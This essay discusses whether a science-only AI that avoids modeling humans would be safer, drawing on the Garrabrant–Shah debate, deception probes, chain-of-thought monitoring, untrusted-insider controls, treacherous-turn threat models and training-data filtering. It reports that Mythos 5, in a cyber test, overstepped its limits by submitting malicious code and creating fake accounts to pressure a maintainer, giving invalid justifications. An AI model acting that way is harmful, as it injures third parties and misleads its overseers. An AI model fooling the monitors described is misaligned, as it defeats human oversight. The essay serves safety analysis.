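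Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines a well-known 2024 experiment in which probes read users' age, gender, education and social status from a Llama model with 94–98% accuracy. A simple program that used only the wording of the conversations, without a language model, scored 92–97% on three of the attributes and 98% on age. The probes may therefore have detected clues in the text rather than conclusions the model had drawn. The model may still have had a picture of its user, but high probe accuracy is not enough to establish this. Even the task Garrabrant considered feasible, finding out whether a system is thinking about people, therefore needs better tests.

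He had no hope for the harder task, but researchers have made some progress on detecting deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell a model's deceptive arguments from its honest ones. The probes' accuracy was no better than chance in the smallest models, 70–80% in larger ones, and over 90% in versions trained to reason at length. By repeatedly removing a pattern of activity that encoded deception and searching for another, they found between 20 and nearly 100 such patterns, depending on the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a single feature that is always active during deception as the easiest possible case, and models may not have such a feature. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses more flexible probes to account for the varied ways models may represent deception, and reports that they catch sabotage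 and deception that a model does not put into words.

These results count against "no hope", but 90% accuracy is too low to enforce a boundary. Suppose one argument in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe classifies both deceptive and honest arguments correctly 90% of the time. Among 1,000 arguments, it will probably catch the deceptive one, but it will also flag about 100 honest ones. Manipulation is also broader than deception, since an AI can manipulate someone with carefully chosen truths.

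### Human text as a third source

Garrabrant and Shah argued about whether human models come from the task or from the feedback. Today's language models have a third source that probably matters more than either. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of human writing, including material on negotiation, flattery and fraud, before giving them any physics problems. If this training adds a million bits of information about people to the hypothetical physics AI, the overseers' 900 bits increase the total by less than 0.1%, rather than tenfold. The 900 bits could still matter, because general writing contains little information about these particular overseers. But a developer who removed those bits would still have a system with extensive information about people.

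In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, Shah called this early training by far the most powerful way yet found to get things into an AI. He also said that many researchers now want to remove writing about AI alignment from the training text. A model might otherwise learn to play a malicious AI, or learn about the safeguards it would have to evade. Removing this writing would hide some of the overseers' methods from a model, but the model could still learn what people are like from the rest of the text.

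A model that knows about people can use that knowledge on a technical task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

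Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies produced similar results.

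### Shah's later view of oversight

Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, still thinks catastrophic misalignment is unlikely. But he told 80,000 Hours that the good behavior of current models contributes little to his optimism. He had originally worried about superhuman systems whose arguments people struggle to follow and whose reasoning may become alien, and he did not think current models had tested that. Garrabrant had a similar worry in 2021. Shah responds that many of the problems will show up early enough for researchers to work on them.

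He relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Current language models can take only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row without writing something down, so they have to write out part of any long piece of reasoning. They are also so good at human language that he did not expect further training to replace it soon with a private code. His rough median estimate was that this monitoring would stay useful for four or five years. At a conference about six months earlier, the audience had split over whether it would stay useful for even one or two years.

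For a physics AI, this might be the closest thing yet to the inspection Garrabrant wanted, since an overseer could look for passages about people. But the loan summaries carried a hidden message even though they were readable, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like Mythos 5's could make monitoring harder.

Once a chain of thought is no longer useful, Shah would rely more on treating an AI as an untrusted insider. The AI would have its own identity on the company's systems and few permissions, and it would have to justify each further permission in writing. These measures limit what the AI can do, so they would work even if nobody could tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A persuasive AI might still talk its way into permissions it should not have, but the written request could later be evidence that it had lied.

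## A science AI that learns nothing about people

Garrabrant wanted researchers to keep open an alternative that leaves people out of both the task and the feedback. Developers would train an AI on science and engineering problems, watch its reasoning, and stop it if it started to think about people. He argued that it may be possible to build an AGI that only solves problems in fields like physics, that such a system may be safer than one that models people, and that it may be enough to "save the world". All three claims have to be true for the idea to work, but he thought this was likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim.

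### The Jupiter plan and STEM AI

In the comments in February 2021, Garrabrant sketched his most concrete plan for saving the world this way, though he later called it silly. Researchers work out what they would do if they had unlimited computing power and perhaps reliable brain scans. Meanwhile, without modeling humans, developers build an AGI that is safe enough to use and good enough at engineering to plan how to turn Jupiter into a computer. People then build the computer and do what the researchers decided on. If nobody has a better idea, they run a literal HCH, with scanned people instead of the trained imitations that IDA relies on.

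An HCH needs a very large computer because if each person consults two helpers, a tree with 40 levels contains about 1.1 trillion people. Garrabrant thought a literal HCH would be much safer than IDA, and that building one required only more computing power and better technology, which a science AI might supply. Donald Hobson asked why anyone who could upload people would bother with a tree. They could let copies of AI safety researchers work in a virtual village for a hundred years while five minutes passed outside, though the copies would have to run about ten million times as fast as ordinary people. Garrabrant considered the village roughly the same idea as HCH.

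Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had already described such a system, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train it purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure it never thinks about anything outside those subjects. Hubinger asked of each proposal whether people would like a system that pursued its training objective (outer alignment), and whether training would produce such a system (inner alignment).

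Hubinger doubted that STEM AI would be outer aligned in the limit, because the best possible problem solvers would probably have goals that conflict with people's. The sandbox is supposed to prevent this, but a system that thinks only about technical problems could still build another AI that thinks about everything else. Developers would therefore have to stop the system from developing any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that every such process is myopic, meaning it ignores the later consequences of its output. He hoped that either would be easier without human models, since modeling an agent may make a system more like one.

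Hubinger also asked whether developers could afford to build each system and whether it would do the jobs people want done. STEM AI would be useless for many of those jobs, though advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous benefits. But it was the only one of the 11 proposals that could not help with alignment research, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. Hubinger suggested concentrating on inventions that could help with alignment, such as whole brain emulation, but he was unsure how well that would work. The Jupiter plan takes the same approach.

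### Whether an unlikely plan deserves effort

Garrabrant could consider his idea unlikely to work and still want people to pursue it. Suppose, with invented numbers, his first claim has a 30% chance of being true, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 20% if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then 3%. If nobody is working on the idea, the first ten researchers might realize a third of its potential, which adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success. IDA might have a 30% chance of success, but if hundreds of people already work on it, ten more might add only half a percentage point. If we ignore the overlap between the two plans, the ten would do more good by working on the less likely one.

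Shah's estimate that IDA is more than a hundred times as likely to work reverses this result. The other plan would then have less than a 0.3% chance of success, and its first ten researchers would add less than 0.1 percentage points. In this example, because the plan is neglected, they would realize 20 times as large a share of its potential as they would of IDA's. That outweighs a tenfold difference in the chance of success, but not a hundredfold one.

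Garrabrant also thought the risks of a science AI were less certain than those of IDA, so research might find a version that is safer than it now looks. According to Shah, Garrabrant thinks the other plans are pretty doomed and is willing to try one that is unlikely to work, while Shah would rather pursue a plan that is likely to work and can cut the risk in half.

### What a smarter system would learn anyway

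Shah thought a science AI would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people. It could hardly carry out a treacherous turn (behaving well while weak or watched, then acting against people once it can succeed) because that requires a good model of people. But he was "way more scared" of an arbitrarily intelligent version. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then attempt a treacherous turn. With IDA, developers could at least hope they had taught the system to try to help.

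Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on such a system forever, since human values have to get into the future at some point. Shah was happy to postpone that problem, and he agreed that a plan doesn't have to work for the greatest possible intelligence. But neither knew how much intelligence the Jupiter plan would take. Garrabrant guessed that it would probably take far more than human-level intelligence, but added "or maybe not". If his guess is right, the plan requires the kind of system that frightened Shah.

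A system might also become dangerous without learning anything specific about humans. Gurkenglas, an audience member, pointed out that an AI could understand agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals. It might then attack whoever is running its sandbox without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found an AI thinking about agents scary, though less so than one thinking about people. Shah would classify such thinking as forbidden.

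Banning thoughts about agents might rule out too much. Garrabrant was very unsure whether a system can do anything really powerful without them. A system that decides how to divide up its own thinking is already a bit like an agent, though he hoped such a system might be powerful enough without thinking about itself. He also expected powerful systems to contain "giant spaghetti code" that pursues goals in ways nobody understands, which would make a ban hard to enforce.

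### Whether science would be enough

Steve Byrnes, also in the audience, doubted that an AI unable to interact with people could compete with other systems, take over the world, or solve all of AI alignment. Garrabrant admitted that he could not give a plausible account of how it would do so under actual physics. But he could imagine a world in which solving one computational puzzle gave people unlimited computing power. An AI that knew only computer science could solve the puzzle, and people could then run a literal HCH. He concluded that whether science is enough depends on facts about the world, not on how intelligence works.

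Shah agreed with Byrnes that such systems would probably be uncompetitive. He would also bet that scientific knowledge alone isn't enough to take over the world, though perhaps not at 99% confidence. Ben Pace, who was relaying questions, thought this was too pessimistic and said that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained a lot of influence. Shah thought gaining that influence would be hard for anyone who was not already a big power.

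Joe Collman asked what would happen next, since someone who has taken charge still has to stop other people from building dangerous AI. That seemed to him the tricky part. Garrabrant again answered with the literal HCH, which would give whoever was in charge a safer source of advice than IDA.

That answer assumes an HCH would do as it is told. Collman suspected that people with enough help would all conclude they should do whatever is best for the world, and so might ignore an unimportant question. By his rough calculation, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second out of humanity's reach, which someone in the tree might think more urgent than a chemistry problem. Shah replied that the tree should consist of people who try to do what the user wants, and that an HCH whose answers dismay its user has failed. Hobson added that other branches would already be working on the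 big questions, so someone near the bottom could help most by solving the chemistry problem. Rob Miles thought that person could infer their position from having a modest budget. Hobson still expected a very large HCH to produce "ultra-viral memes", ideas that spread through the tree because they are catchy, and Charlie Steiner thought an HCH quite unlikely to preserve human values at all.

In his 2019 comment, Shah raised a different problem with any decisive plan. The AI and its operators would have to gain control of the world, but the AI could not consider how society would respond to its actions. That seemed to limit them to plans that people devised, with the AI supplying a new technology as a kind of "superpower". He thought this would be particularly difficult, though he had no strong argument beyond intuition. The Jupiter plan fits this limit, since people choose the plan and the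 AI works out the engineering. People would still have to predict, without the AI's help, how the rest of society would react to Jupiter being taken apart.

Shah also argued that research on such systems matters mainly if a single developer gets far enough ahead to give up the most useful kind of AI, or if global coordination is very strong, because otherwise someone else will build the more useful system with human models.

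### Scientific work with and without human data

Shah was almost certain that an AI could do some superhuman scientific work without modeling humans. His example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. But AlphaFold does only that one job. Shah thought it would be much easier to train an AI to reason well about science in general if it learned from people, and he would probably have bet against training one without doing so.

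Garrabrant replied that developers could build what people know about good decision-making into the system from the start. He was not worried that this would teach it much about people, and he doubted that how people actually make decisions is more instructive than their ideas about how to make them well. Shah tentatively disagreed. For training, Garrabrant suggested problems that a computer could in principle solve by trying every possibility, as it could with Go. An AI could practice on these much as Go programs play against themselves, and people could then try to turn questions about quantum computers into problems of that kind. He didn't know how to get from there to a brain scanner.

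Garrabrant also suggested that AI developers would have ended up closer to his proposal if nobody had worried about safety. Shah thought they would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward function, and Garrabrant conceded that this was probably right. Developers have since moved further from Garrabrant's proposal by building systems that learn from human writing as well as human feedback.

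On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Mathematics is probably the science best suited to Garrabrant's idea, because a program can check an answer without knowing anything about people. Yet the proof came first from a model trained on human text. This suggests that developers who leave out such text will fall behind, though it doesn't prove that the text was necessary.

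The proof also provides one of the benefits of avoiding human models without avoiding them. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People had to confirm that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't have to be persuaded by the proof itself. Claude may know a great deal about what impresses mathematicians, but that knowledge doesn't help it get a proof past the checker.

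Checking a proof is very close to the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, but it covers only the proof, not anything else the system did while looking for it. An invention like a brain scanner would be harder to audit. Engineers could test whether it scans brains, but not whether it also does something they never thought to test for.

At least one company is trying to do without human data. David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for the investor Sequoia, describe the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, praises the goal of a system that discovers knowledge "from its own experience, rather than ours".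 The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

Constantin (2026) noted in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the company still had no product in September. She reports Silver's argument that language models cannot reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have already written. Silver wants agents to make discoveries by acting inside simulated worlds. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, is evidence against his argument about language models.

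An AI that learns without human data may still learn about people, or about agents in general. Huang and Lin imagine that Silver's system could rediscover language, which would probably require some idea of a listener. If its simulated worlds contain other agents, it will also have a reason to predict and outwit them. Unless its developers also restrict what it can learn about, such a system could reason in the alien way that worried Garrabrant without the ignorance of people that he hoped would make it safe.

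### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers could also start with ordinary text and remove the parts about whatever they don't want the AI to know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might be relevant to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. On one version of a test about the missing subject, the filtered models did no better than chance. They were about as good as an unfiltered model at everything else the team measured.

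O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant to learning it. Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it, and further training usually undoes this within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the missing knowledge back either. However, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, so the experiment does not rule out that a system trained for longer on more text could catch up.

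The filtered models could still use the information when somebody supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Another method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, made them much worse at this. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained a model on the subject and put the answer in the prompt.

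Removing human psychology from training data would be much harder than removing a branch of biology. Developers can find papers about viruses by searching for a list of terms, but almost everything people write reveals something about how they think. Even a physics textbook may explain an idea twice because students find it difficult. Developers could remove much more text, or train only on equations and measurements, but the system would then lose much of what makes current models good at science.

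The results with prompts are also relevant to Shah's worry that a smarter system would learn about people after training. A science AI that could search the web or question its operators might not have to work out human psychology for itself, because it could find a description and use it as the filtered models used the biology summaries.
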